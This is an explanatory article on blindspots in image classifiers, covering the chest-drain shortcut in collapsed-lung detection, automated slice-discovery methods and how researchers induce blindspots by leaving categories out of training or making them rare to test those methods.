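# Induced blindspots in image classifiers and how they test methods for finding model failures

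## Image classifiers and the errors that average accuracy hides

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into categories, such as car or no car, or healthy lung or collapsed lung. Even if a classifier makes few mistakes overall, they may be concentrated in one kind of image, such as cars photographed from the inside. A blindspot is a group of images that a person can name and on which the classifier does much worse than on the rest. Since about 2020, computer scientists have proposed algorithms that search for blindspots automatically. Nobody has a complete list of a real classifier's blindspots, so nobody can directly count how many an algorithm misses. Researchers therefore train classifiers to have a weakness chosen in advance, called an induced blindspot, and check whether the algorithm finds it.

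### Training and measuring a classifier

Nearly all current image classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose result depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Nobody writes down the rules that tell a car from a lorry. Developers collect images, attach the correct category to each (its label), and let a training procedure adjust the weights. For every image the network outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 for each category, and a loss function ℓ turns the mismatch between that output and the label into a penalty. Training looks for the classifier f with the lowest average penalty over the n training images, where xᵢ is an image and yᵢ its label:

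R(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Training can leave a rare kind of image badly classified while barely raising the average loss. Each image has a weight of 1/n, so a kind that makes up 1% of the training set supplies only 1% of the terms in the sum. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple mathematical case in which accuracy on a rare group approaches zero as the group's share of the data shrinks, even though there is a classifier that handles every group well.

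Developers usually divide their labelled images into training, validation and test sets. They adjust the model's weights using only the training set, and use the validation set to make choices such as when to stop training. At the end, they use the test set to estimate performance on new images. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, used 64% of their chest X-rays for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing, and stopped training once the validation result had not improved for five passes through the data. They divided the images by patient, so no patient appeared in more than one set.

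Splitting the images into training, validation and test sets guards against a network that has merely memorised its training images, but offers little protection against a weakness common to all three sets. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) formally states the standard assumption that all three come from the same distribution. Under this assumption, a group that is rare in the training set will be about as rare in the test set, where it hardly affects the score.

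The most familiar score is accuracy, the share of images that the classifier gets right. Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of a category's images that the classifier correctly assigns to it. Precision is the share of images assigned to a category that actually belong to it. A hypothetical test set of 1,000 photographs, 400 of which show a car, illustrates what these scores can hide.

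| Images | Number | Classified correctly | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vintage cars | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Other cars | 360 | 350 | 97% |
| No car | 600 | 590 | 98% |
| All images | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The classifier misses three in every four vintage cars, even though its accuracy is 95% and its recall for cars is 90% (360 out of 400). Those misses account for 30 of its 50 errors, but correcting all of them would raise accuracy only to 98%.

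A developer who knew which photographs showed vintage cars could calculate the 25% in seconds. But that requires metadata (annotations beyond the class label), and most image collections have little of it. Without metadata, the developer has to look through the errors. *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, describes a widely used network that had to pick out cars among 50,000 photographs. The network made 155 errors, and the researchers found it hard and slow to spot a pattern by eye, even among so few.

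### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

The best-known example is a network for reading chest X-rays, which Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Its training data came from a public collection of 112,120 images. The network missed some cases of pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air leaking between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat this with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. A radiologist who reviewed the network's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain in the picture. The team then labeled every collapsed lung in the test set as having a drain or not.

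The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The network did worse on untreated patients, who most need a correct reading because an untreated collapse can kill.

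The gap alone does not prove that the network relied on the drain, because patients with drains might have larger collapses that are easier to see. Later work by Li and colleagues makes that explanation less likely. They tested eight newer networks on the smallest quarter of collapses, where size varies little. When they trained only a final layer on top of each network, the best reached a sensitivity of 0.967 on images with a drain, but all eight did no better than random guessing on images without one. Further training of the whole network helped somewhat, raising the best sensitivity without a drain to 0.720. The same networks were also poor at outlining small collapses, with or without a drain, which is consistent with their having relied heavily on the drain to classify images.

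The size of the effect varies between models. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, compared six models that learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, and five did better on images with drains. The exception, CXR-CLIP, was no better than chance at recognising collapsed lungs on another dataset, so it had little performance to lose. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained a new final layer for MedCLIP, one of the other five, and found only a small gap, 0.840 against 0.812. However, their drain labels for healthy patients came from another network, and three of the five such images they inspected were mislabelled. Errors like these make any comparison between the groups less reliable.

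Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named the general problem hidden stratification, in which a labelled class contains unrecognised subsets and a model performs better on some than on others. One cause is a misleading feature that accompanies the condition, such as the drain. They also found the effect in subsets that were rare, had unreliable labels, or had subtle visible signs. For example, a network for hip fractures detected 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of the subtle ones.

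*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) reports that audits of medical classifiers still mostly group images by whatever the hospital recorded. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that the readily available records do not always match the failures that matter clinically. For example, CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, does not record which images show a chest drain, so for *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) researchers had to train a second network to guess.

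### Representations, clusters and CLIP

If the metadata are missing, the network may still contain some information about the hidden group. A classifier's early layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called the representation or embedding, and a simple final layer turns that list into confidences. In the eight networks that Li and colleagues compared, the list had between 512 and 1,536 entries. These entries can serve as coordinates that give each image a position in a space of many dimensions.

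Images that look alike tend to land close together in this space, because the early layers respond to edges, textures and shapes, and images that share many of these produce similar numbers. The final layer can draw only a simple boundary between classes, so training pushes the earlier layers to place images of one class on the same side of it. Unlabelled groups within a class can still remain separate. Sohoni and colleagues found that a network for telling benign from malignant skin lesions placed benign lesions with a brightly coloured patch in a different region from those without one, although the labels did not record the patches.

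They also gave a reason to expect two groups to be separated in the representation when the classifier performs differently on them. The final layer computes its output only from the representation, so if both groups had the same distribution of representations, the classifier would have to do equally well on both. A gap in accuracy therefore implies some separation, and a larger gap implies more, though the groups may still overlap. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* objects that training pushes networks to discard variation irrelevant to the label, such as small differences in how a scanner produced the image, so the representation may contain little information for a search to use.

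Clustering is the standard way to look for such groups. A clustering algorithm receives the points without any labels and divides them into sets of near neighbours. The simplest version, k-means, starts with k provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments settle. A Gaussian mixture model is more flexible. It treats the points as draws from K overlapping clouds, each with the bell-shaped density of a Gaussian (normal) distribution:

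p(z) = Σₖ πₖ N(z; μₖ, Σₖ)

Here z is the representation of an image, πₖ is the share of points in cloud k, μₖ is the cloud's centre, and the matrix Σₖ describes its spread and direction. An algorithm adjusts πₖ, μₖ and Σₖ to make the observed points as probable as possible. Each image then gets a probability for each cloud, such as 0.8 for one and 0.2 for another, whereas k-means assigns it to a single cluster. Sohoni and colleagues found that both techniques often overlooked small clusters, even well-separated ones, and rare groups with poor performance frequently form small clusters. Asking for more clusters recovers some of these groups but also produces spurious ones.

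The representation can come from a model other than the classifier being tested. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image network and a text network trained together on pictures and their captions. Training moves each picture closer to its own caption and away from the others, placing images and text in one shared space. An image can then be classified by comparing it with phrases. Sourget and colleagues measured how close an X-ray was to "Chest" followed by the name of a disease and to "Chest No Findings", then converted the two similarities into a probability. The shared space also helps in finding blindspots, because the phrases nearest to a cluster of images can describe what the images have in common.

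### From "unknown unknowns" to automated discovery

Research on systematic errors is older than these tools. In 2011, *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, borrowed the phrase "unknown unknowns" for cases in which a model is confident and wrong. It contrasted these with known unknowns, where the model's low confidence gives a warning. The difference matters because people tend to check only the doubtful cases. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* gives the example of a system that may pass a photograph to a person when it is unsure whether the photograph shows a cat, but not when it is sure.

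Attenberg and colleagues paid people up to 50 cents for each web page that fooled a classifier, with larger rewards for more confident mistakes. A hate speech classifier misclassified 27% of the submitted pages, compared with 9% of pages in a conventional sample that covered all confidence levels evenly. The errors seemed to fall into coherent areas rather than being isolated. The same idea was soon applied to images.

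In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) automated part of the search for model errors, and described their method as the first to do so. Their algorithm grouped images by their features and the model's confidence, then chose which images a person should label, sampling more often from groups where it had already found errors. In an early example of an induced failure, they tested it on classifiers trained with black dogs and non-black cats, which confidently labelled white and brown dogs as cats.

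Oakden-Rayner and colleagues brought the problem to medical imaging in 2019 and tried k-means on their networks' representations. Methods that need no one to supply labels during the search soon followed. Sohoni and colleagues published the first version of GEORGE in 2020, and Spotlight, Barlow and Domino appeared within the next two years. These methods take a trained classifier and a set of labelled images and return a list of suspected blindspots.

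### Why researchers create the failure themselves

A suspected blindspot is hard to verify, as the 2019 k-means experiment showed. On the chest X-rays, drains appeared in 17% of images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster, so the algorithm had roughly separated the images with drains from those without. On bone X-rays it failed. Images showing metal hardware, which the network classified easily, were about equally common in both clusters. The researchers could tell the success from the failure only because a radiologist had already identified the groups by hand.

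Most classifiers have no such answer key. For years, researchers looked at the images that a method returned and judged whether they seemed to belong together, but this doesn't show how many blindspots the method missed. A high error rate among the returned images is also weak evidence of a blindspot. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) point out that a random handful of misclassified images has a high error rate too, and may have nothing else in common. If the key is incomplete, a returned group that is missing from it may be a false alarm or a real blindspot that nobody knew about. Completing the key for a real dataset would mean checking every nameable subset of the images, which Plumb and colleagues regard as impractical.

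When researchers induce a failure, they know in advance at least part of what a method should find. They pick a group whose members they can already identify, then leave it out of the training images, tie it to a misleading feature or give it wrong labels. Once they have confirmed that the resulting classifier does badly on the group, they can compare a method's output with the group's known members, image by image. Researchers still test new methods against known answers of this general kind. *CB-SLICE* (2026), for example, scores its method on how well it recovers error groups known beforehand.

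## What makes a set of images a blindspot

Plumb and colleagues define a blindspot by two conditions. Take a classifier f and a set D of labelled images. A subset Ψ of D is a blindspot if it is coherent, meaning that a concept people understand unites its images, and if the classifier does much worse on it than on the rest:

p(f, Ψ) ≪ p(f, D \ Ψ)

Here p is a measure of performance such as recall, and D \ Ψ is the set of images in D that are not in Ψ. In the previous section's hypothetical test set, the classifier correctly classified 25% of the vintage cars and 98% of the other 960 images. The vintage cars therefore meet both conditions.

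The symbol ≪ leaves open how much worse is "much worse". Eyuboglu and colleagues put a number there, ε, whose value depends on the application. They start from a slice, which is any group of examples that share a characteristic, and let S be 1 for images in the slice and 0 for all others. The classifier f underperforms on the slice if

E[m(f(X), Y) | S = 1] < E[m(f(X), Y) | S = 0] − ε

where X is an image, Y its label, m a score such as accuracy, and E the average. This average runs over the whole population from which the images come, whereas Plumb and colleagues' formula covers only the images in D. A score measured on 20 images is thus only an estimate of the quantity in the second formula, and possibly a poor one.

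### The discovery problem

Blindspot discovery is the task of finding all of a classifier's blindspots using only f and D. A discovery method returns sets of images, most important first, which are called its hypothesised blindspots. Plumb and colleagues exclude several kinds of help that other research on systematic errors had used. The method receives no metadata, because a developer would have to foresee every relevant type of error to provide useful metadata. It receives no counterfactual images, which are altered versions of a picture, such as a kitchen photo with the person removed. No human guides the search, although someone may look at the results afterwards and describe what the images in each set have in common.

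The method should also work on networks of any structure. Some recent methods work only on certain kinds. *CB-SLICE*, for example, requires a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts named concepts such as "dark skin" and then computes the class from those predictions. This restriction lets it trace an error to the concepts that the network got wrong.

D should contain only images the network did not train on. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) points out that deep networks often fit their training images almost perfectly, so the few mistakes they make on those images reveal little about how they will handle new ones.

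### Why both conditions are needed

The coherence condition excludes random sets of errors, such as 20 picked at random from the 50 mistakes in the car example. But coherence comes in degrees, and even random errors have some. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) reports a user study in which 15 computer science students saw sets of 20 images and were asked for one description that fitted as many as possible. The description fitted 8.8 images on average when the set was a random sample of errors on one type of object, and about 12.9 when the set came from one of two discovery methods.

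A coherent set can also mislead. Plumb and colleagues imagine a classifier that correctly classifies 90% of images of "zebras with people". A discovery method might return only the other 10%. Every image in that set shows zebras with people, and the classifier gets all of them wrong, so a developer could conclude that it always fails on zebras with people.

This set is a blindspot under a literal reading of the first formula. The second formula excludes it because membership depends on a shared characteristic, and the correctly classified nine-tenths of the images have that characteristic too. Johnson and colleagues remove the ambiguity by defining a group as all the images in D that match a description.

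The zebra problem arises in practice because discovery methods look for errors and so tend to return unrepresentative samples. *CB-SLICE* clusters only misclassified images, so every set it returns has an accuracy of zero. Its output alone does not show how many correctly classified images fit the same description. Plumb and colleagues propose a two-step check. A person first describes what the returned images have in common. Researchers then gather new images that fit the description, without knowing how the classifier does on them, and measure its accuracy on them. Many plausible descriptions fail this kind of check.

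### Descriptions that are too broad

The tench, a freshwater fish, is one of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs. Earlier research had found that a network recognised tench partly by the hands of the people holding them, which suggested that tench without people holding them might be a blindspot. Plumb and colleagues arranged the tench photographs on a two-dimensional map of the network's representation, coloured each by the network's confidence, and examined the photographs in the low-confidence regions. They then collected 40 images from the web for each of three descriptions.

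| Description | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Tench with people holding them | 40 of 40 | 100% |
| Tench in a net | 39 of 40 | 98% |
| Tench underwater | 35 of 40 | 88% |

Nobody is holding the fish in the second and third groups, but the network did almost as well on tench in a net as on tench in someone's hands. The problem seems to be with tench underwater. Pooling the two groups gives an accuracy of 74 out of 80, or 93%, which is too low for tench in a net and too high for tench underwater. A developer who believed that the network struggles whenever nobody is holding the fish might waste effort collecting photographs of fish in nets.

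The samples are small, though. The net and underwater groups differ by four images, and if the network were equally accurate on both, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. The experiment is a reason to doubt the broad description, but it does not firmly establish the narrower one.

The same problem can affect any blindspot defined by metadata. If annotators recorded whether a person appears in each picture but not whether the fish is underwater, a developer can measure only the broad group. Plumb and colleagues note that a smaller, unrecorded group inside it may account for the whole gap. A description can also be too narrow, and sometimes two descriptions cover the same failures equally well.

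### Boundaries that are gradual

Baseball gloves show a different difficulty, which is that a blindspot may have no sharp edge. Earlier work had reported that, in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with annotated objects, a network did badly on gloves without people. On their map, Plumb and colleagues found another weak region, where the pictures showed gloves with people but no baseball field. The network's confidence fell gradually towards this region instead of dropping at its edge. Just outside it, almost all the photographs showed a baseball field, but confidence was still lower than usual.

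In this case, the concept has a fairly clear boundary, but there is no clear line between images the classifier handles well and those it handles poorly. Grouping images by whether they contain a field leaves out some that are difficult for the classifier, while grouping them by its confidence includes some that don't fit the description.

The concept can also be vague. Johnson and colleagues warned their participants against the description "small tennis rackets", because readers would disagree about which rackets are small. They gave "tennis rackets without people" as an example of a good description. The instructions listed accuracy as 41.2% on this group and 86.6% on rackets with people.

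One response is to replace yes-or-no membership with a score. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) studies object detectors, which locate objects in an image as well as naming them. It uses a model that handles both images and text to score, from 0 to 1, how well each object fits a description such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". It then ranks the objects by score and checks whether errors become more frequent as the fit improves. This raised F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, by an average of 3.7% compared with using a fixed threshold on the error rate.

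The gain is modest. A description passes the test if errors rise steeply enough in any one stretch of the ranking, even if they don't rise throughout. Scores also suit vague concepts better than the baseball glove example, where people can usually agree on whether a picture shows a field.

### Hard images

The network that Plumb and colleagues examined also did worse on cups without dining tables, including cups in bathrooms, living rooms, bedrooms and sports stadiums. The network may have relied on the table as a clue. The cup's size could also explain the result, because a cup on a dining table fills much more of the picture than a cup in a stadium crowd, which may shrink to a few pixels when software resizes the photograph for the network. The researchers left open which explanation was right. They raised the same question about ties in pictures of buses, where the tie often belongs to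 the driver and is tiny.

Under either definition, cups in stadiums are a blindspot if accuracy on them is low enough, whatever the cause. But the right fix depends on the cause. More photographs of cups away from tables might correct a reliance on tables, but they cannot restore detail that resizing has removed. A developer could try to separate the explanations by comparing cups of the same pixel size with and without a table, much as Li and colleagues compared small lung collapses with and without a chest drain.

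Current practice generally counts hard images as blindspots. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark contains 42 failure groups defined by three computer vision researchers, and one of its three categories is "intrinsic visual difficulty", which covers failures caused by how the object itself looks. But a set of images may not be a blindspot just because the objects in it are small. Zhang and colleagues tested the description "very distant cars", found no consistent trend in the errors, and rejected it.

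### Blindspots and related problems

A spurious correlation is a relationship in the training data between a class and a feature that does not define it, such as the link between collapsed lungs (the class) and chest drains (the feature). It can cause a blindspot, which is the set of images on which the classifier then fails. Eyuboglu and colleagues define that set as the images in which only the class or only the feature is present. In the chest X-ray example, these are images of collapsed lungs without a drain, which the classifier tends to miss, and healthy lungs with a drain, which may cause false alarms.

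A correlation causes a blindspot only if the classifier uses it, and blindspots also have other causes. Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed 13 documented cases of systematic error, including a few from speech and text. They attributed seven to correlations, five to rarity in the training data and one to faulty labels.

Faulty labels in the test images can make a correct classifier look wrong. Plumb and colleagues found a group of images wrongly labelled as tench, to which the network correctly gave an average confidence of only 10% for that class. In other cases it is unclear whether the network or the label is wrong. A network was less likely to recognise a library when the photograph showed a single bookshelf, but ImageNet also has a "bookcase" category, which fits such a picture at least as well.

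A blindspot is a group of images, whereas an outlier is a single image unlike most others, but the images in a blindspot can also be outliers. Plumb and colleagues found that the images in one known blindspot, frisbees without dogs or people, were scattered on the map like outliers instead of clustered together. An algorithm that searches for clusters may miss these images, even though a person can easily name what they share.

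The images in a blindspot are ordinary pictures that the classifier performs badly on. They differ from adversarial examples, which are images that someone has deliberately altered to fool a classifier, often with changes too small for people to see.

Distribution shift means that the images a classifier is used on differ, as a whole, from those it was trained on. A blindspot can exist without any shift, but a shift can make it cause many more errors. If half the images in the car example showed vintage cars, instead of 4%, overall accuracy would fall from 95% to about 61%, even though the classifier had not changed. Real cases often involve both. The survey by Eyuboglu and colleagues includes pneumonia and COVID-19 classifiers whose weaknesses researchers found when they tested them on X-rays from other hospitals.

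### What the definition leaves to convention

Researchers choose how large the gap must be. Johnson and colleagues mostly used a threshold of 20 percentage points. In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) required at least 10 to count a failure as induced in a chest X-ray classifier. The gap for tench underwater, about 12 points below tench in someone's hands, would meet only the 10-point threshold. A small gap in percentage points can also be a large relative difference. A fall in accuracy from 99% to 97% triples the number of errors, which may matter a great deal in medicine.

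Neither formula sets a minimum number of images. A detailed enough description may fit only one misclassified photograph, on which the classifier's accuracy is 0%. To avoid drawing conclusions from too few images, Johnson and colleagues judged a description only if they could find at least 15 images that matched it. This left 136 of the 180 descriptions their participants wrote.

Researchers also differ in what they compare the group with. The gap for the vintage cars, which the model classifies with 25% accuracy, depends on this choice.

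| Comparison group | Accuracy | Gap | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other images | 98% | 73 points | Plumb and colleagues; Eyuboglu and colleagues |
| All images, vintage cars included | 95% | 70 points | Yu and colleagues |
| All cars, vintage cars included | 90% | 65 points | Johnson and colleagues |
| All other cars | 97% | 72 points | Liu and colleagues |

The choice hardly matters for a group this small with a gap this large, but it can change the result in closer cases. If a group makes up a share w of the images, its gap to the overall average is 1 − w times its gap to the rest. A group that contains half the images and scores 30 points below the other half is therefore only 15 points below average, and would not meet a 20-point threshold. Comparing a group only with other images of its class helps to pick out the kinds that are unusually hard for that class. If a classifier is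 poor at cups in general, for example, almost any set of cups will score below the rest of the collection.

Johnson and colleagues measured how much the choice of comparison group matters. When they compared each described group with the 100 images that CLIP rated closest to a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli", 51% of the descriptions passed the 20-point threshold. When they compared each group with all images of the class, only 37% passed. More passed in the first comparison because CLIP had mostly selected easy images, which raised the accuracy that each group was compared against. For example, the classifier found the broccoli in 88% of CLIP's selection but in only 58% of all broccoli images.

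Coherence depends on who is judging. Eyuboglu and colleagues intend the judge to be an expert in the field, and "patients without chest drains" means more to a doctor than to most people. Johnson and colleagues had three participants describe each of 40 sets from discovery methods. The three descriptions were equivalent for 25% of the sets and all different for 30%. Of the 48 pairs of descriptions that at least one of two annotators considered synonymous, the annotators disagreed about 22.

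Yu and colleagues try to measure coherence without a human judge. They link each image to its nearest neighbours in a representation, then compute the average number of links between an image in the set and the set's other members. In a collection of celebrity portraits, this number rose as they narrowed the group, for instance from everyone to blond people and then to blond men. The variance of the representations, a simpler measure of spread, should have fallen as the group narrowed but did not always do so.

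However, the link count measures how close images are in one particular representation, not whether they share a concept that a person could name. A tight cluster may have no such concept, and the scattered frisbees would score badly although they are easy to describe. Researchers who induce a blindspot can avoid most of this difficulty by choosing a group already named in the annotations, such as zebras, before they train the classifier.

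## Leaving a category out of the training images

The most intuitive way to induce a blindspot is to leave one kind of image out of the classifier's training data. Suppose the classifier decides whether a photograph contains an animal. Researchers pick a category within that class, such as zebras, and use the annotations to find and remove every photograph of a zebra from the training set. They also remove zebras from the validation set, so that performance on them cannot influence which version of the model they keep. The zebras stay in the test set with their correct label, "animal". After training, the researchers compare recall on zebras with recall on other animals. If recall on zebras is much lower, they have induced a blindspot and know which images belong to it.

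Leaving a category out is appealing because every label stays correct and because similar gaps arise by accident. For example, a collection of animal photos taken in one country may include no zebras. But the omission may not create a blindspot, since a classifier can correctly label images of things that were absent from its training data.

### Rare categories

A milder version of this method keeps the category in the training set but makes it rare. To test *Domino*, Eyuboglu and colleagues built datasets in which one subclass made up between 1% and 10% of its class. They mostly drew on collections such as ImageNet, whose labels form a hierarchy, so a broad label could serve as the class and a narrower one as the rare subclass. They kept a test setting only if the trained model's accuracy on the subclass was at least 10 percentage points lower than elsewhere. Of their 1,235 settings with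 trained models, 202 used a rare subclass. That number includes only settings that passed the check, so it doesn't show how often rarity fails to produce a blindspot.

The case for expecting a failure is that rare images supply few of the terms in the average training loss. If a category makes up a share w of the training images, that average splits into two parts:

R(f) = (1 − w) R_rest(f) + w R_category(f)

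Leaving the category out sets w to zero, so the second part has no effect on training. If the category is merely rare, classifying it correctly lowers the average loss only slightly. For example, if half of 10,000 training images show animals and 1% of those show zebras, there are 50 zebra images and w is 0.005. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the network's confidence in the correct class. If that confidence is 0.1 for every zebra instead of 0.9, the average loss rises by only 0.011. Lowering the confidence on all the other images from 0.91 to 0.90 would raise it by about the same amount.

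This argument weakens late in training. Once the network fits the common images almost perfectly, 50 misclassified zebras can account for most of the remaining loss, so the network may learn them, though perhaps by memorising those 50 pictures. The argument also leaves out what the network learns from other images. With a small w, training puts little pressure on the network to lower the loss on zebras, but that loss may already be low if the features that identify horses and cows also work for zebras.

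### Fifty failed attempts

Plumb and colleagues tested complete exclusion in 50 synthetic settings. Software drew simple images with a background, geometric shapes and sometimes text, and a network had to tell whether a square was present. Each intended blindspot was a combination of five to seven features, such as a speckled background, a striped square of a certain colour, and text. The researchers removed every image with that combination from training. This failed to induce the intended blindspots in all 50 settings, as the network's recall on the missing images was not significantly worse. Training on wrong labels did induce every intended blindspot.

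A likely reason, though the experiment did not test it, is that the network had already seen every feature of the missing images, just not together. It had seen striped squares on plain backgrounds, speckled backgrounds behind plain squares, and text beside both. A square detector that works on all of these will probably work on the missing combination too. To fail there, the network would have had to learn an exception, and the training images contained no evidence for one.

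Removing a narrow combination also hardly changes how features correlate with the label. In a simplified case, images have five features, each present or absent with equal probability. One of the five is the square, so images with a square come in 16 equally common combinations of the other four. Before the removal, 8 of the 16 (50%) include text. If the missing combination includes text, 7 of the remaining 15 (47%) do, so text, which was useless for predicting squares before, is still almost useless.

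The result is therefore strong evidence about missing combinations of familiar features, but weak evidence about missing categories with an unfamiliar look. "Elephants with people", a blindspot that Plumb and colleagues later induced in photographs by mislabelling, is a combination. If they had left such pictures out instead, the training set would still have contained elephants alone and people with other animals. Zebras are a mixed case because their stripes are unusual, but their outline is close to a horse's and they stand in the same sort of grassland as other animals.

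The real rare slices that Eyuboglu and colleagues collected from earlier research also often involve an unfamiliar look. For example, public object recognition systems often misidentify household items from low-income communities and non-Western countries. The researchers attribute the errors to differences in both the objects and their surroundings.

### Black dogs and white cats

In an early experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues, leaving non-black dogs out of the training images led a classifier to label some of them as cats. They divided 25,000 photographs equally between training and testing, and limited only the training half to black dogs and non-black cats. Their algorithm searched the test images that the classifier labelled "cat" with a confidence above 0.65, and requested the true label for a fifth of them. It chose many white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and fewer white cats, which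 the classifier had seen in training.

The training images left out black cats as well as white dogs, so colour perfectly predicted the class. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the missing dogs from the effect of the misleading colour. Separating them is hard in principle, because leaving out a category creates a misleading clue whenever its distinctive features still occur in another class. If the researchers had removed only the white and brown dogs, every white or brown animal left in training would still have been a cat. Similarly, if zebras were left out, stripes might appear mainly on shirts and awnings, and so count as evidence against an animal.

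The main results also come from a decision tree, which classified images through a series of yes-or-no questions about whether particular image patches were present. Such a model is less likely than a neural network to learn features that would carry over to dogs of another colour, such as the shape of a muzzle.

### Classes made of unseen kinds

The BREEDS benchmarks test the effect of missing categories on a much larger scale. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) grouped ImageNet's categories into broader classes and randomly divided the categories in each class into two sets. They trained networks to recognize the broader classes using one set, then tested them on the same task using the other. The class "truck", for instance, had fire engines and pickups in one set and tractors and forklifts in the other.

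ImageNet's own hierarchy groups classes by word meaning, so it places umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings", although they look nothing alike. Santurkar and colleagues rearranged it by hand so that the members of a class shared visual features, and then built four tasks. The results below are for ResNet-50, a widely used network, trained from scratch. The last column gives its accuracy on the unseen kinds after the researchers retrained only its final layer on labelled images of those kinds.

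| Task | Kinds per class | Accuracy on seen kinds | Accuracy on unseen kinds | Unseen kinds, final layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 20 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
| Entity-30 | 8 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| Living-17 | 4 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
| Non-living-26 | 4 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

The drops range from 29 to 46 points. People handled the same change well, so the drops are not simply due to classes that make no visual sense. Annotators saw example images from two unnamed groups and sorted new images into them. Their accuracy was only slightly lower when the new images showed unseen kinds, and in two of the four tasks the difference was within the margin of error. The best network was more accurate than the annotators on seen kinds but less accurate on unseen ones.

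Retraining the final layer recovered between 58% and 81% of the lost accuracy. The earlier layers must therefore have encoded much of the information needed to classify the unseen kinds, but the original final layer used it poorly. This is encouraging for methods that search for blindspots in the classifier's own representation.

Santurkar and colleagues also varied how closely the unseen kinds were related to the seen ones. Networks lost more accuracy when the split put different branches of a class on opposite sides than when it put close relatives on both sides. This fits the idea that leaving images out of training reduces accuracy most when they look unlike the training images.

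BREEDS leaves out half the kinds in every class at once, far more than the zebra recipe does, and in Living-17 the network learns each class from only two kinds. An average drop in accuracy over many unseen kinds also doesn't show that each one is a blindspot, and the size of the drop varied widely between classes.

Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) show that variation more clearly in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*. Their largest test has 25 broad categories, with 383 kinds in training and 3,872 others held back. The categories differ greatly in how many kinds are in training and in how much holding back the others hurts a ResNet-50 trained from scratch.

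| Category | Kinds in training | Accuracy on seen kinds | Accuracy on unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big cat | 3 | 96.0% | 5.3% |
| Bear | 2 | 88.3% | 19.3% |
| Cat | 5 | 89.7% | 67.0% |
| Fish | 11 | 94.3% | 81.3% |
| Bird | 34 | 97.7% | 91.3% |
| Dog | 117 | 98.7% | 96.0% |

A classifier trained on 117 kinds of dog has little trouble recognizing another. The pattern has exceptions. Vegetables, with 11 kinds in training, lost more accuracy than footwear, with 4. The categories also differ in other ways, so Su and colleagues ran a controlled version in which each category had the same number of training images, spread over one to four kinds. Accuracy on unseen kinds rose from 26.1% with one kind in training to 45.8% with four.

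The near-total failure on big cats may also have occurred because "cat" is one of the other 24 categories, which gives the classifier an obvious wrong label for an unfamiliar big cat. A classifier that only decides between "animal" and "no animal" has no such lookalike class for zebras, so removing them from a training set that still contains horses, cows and giraffes may well do little harm.

When absence from training does cause errors, they are hard to detect from the classifier's confidence or its internal representation. In the test with 25 categories, ResNet-50's accuracy was 30 points lower on unseen kinds, but its average confidence was only 11 points lower. Su and colleagues also measured how far each image lay from the nearest class centre in the network's representation. Unseen kinds were slightly closer than seen ones, so a search for outliers would miss them.

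The size of the effect also depends on how the classifier works. A generative classifier learns what images of each class look like and picks the class under which a new image is most probable, while an ordinary classifier only learns to tell the classes apart. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) compares the two types on Living-17 and Entity-30. Among classifiers with the same accuracy on seen kinds, the generative ones were more accurate on unseen kinds, and their advantage was much larger on Entity-30.

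### When a pretrained model has already seen the category

The networks in BREEDS, and most of those that Su and colleagues tested, started from random weights. Developers now often fine-tune instead, taking a network already trained on a huge collection of images and training it further on their own. If that collection included zebras, removing them from the second round of training does not make them new to the network.

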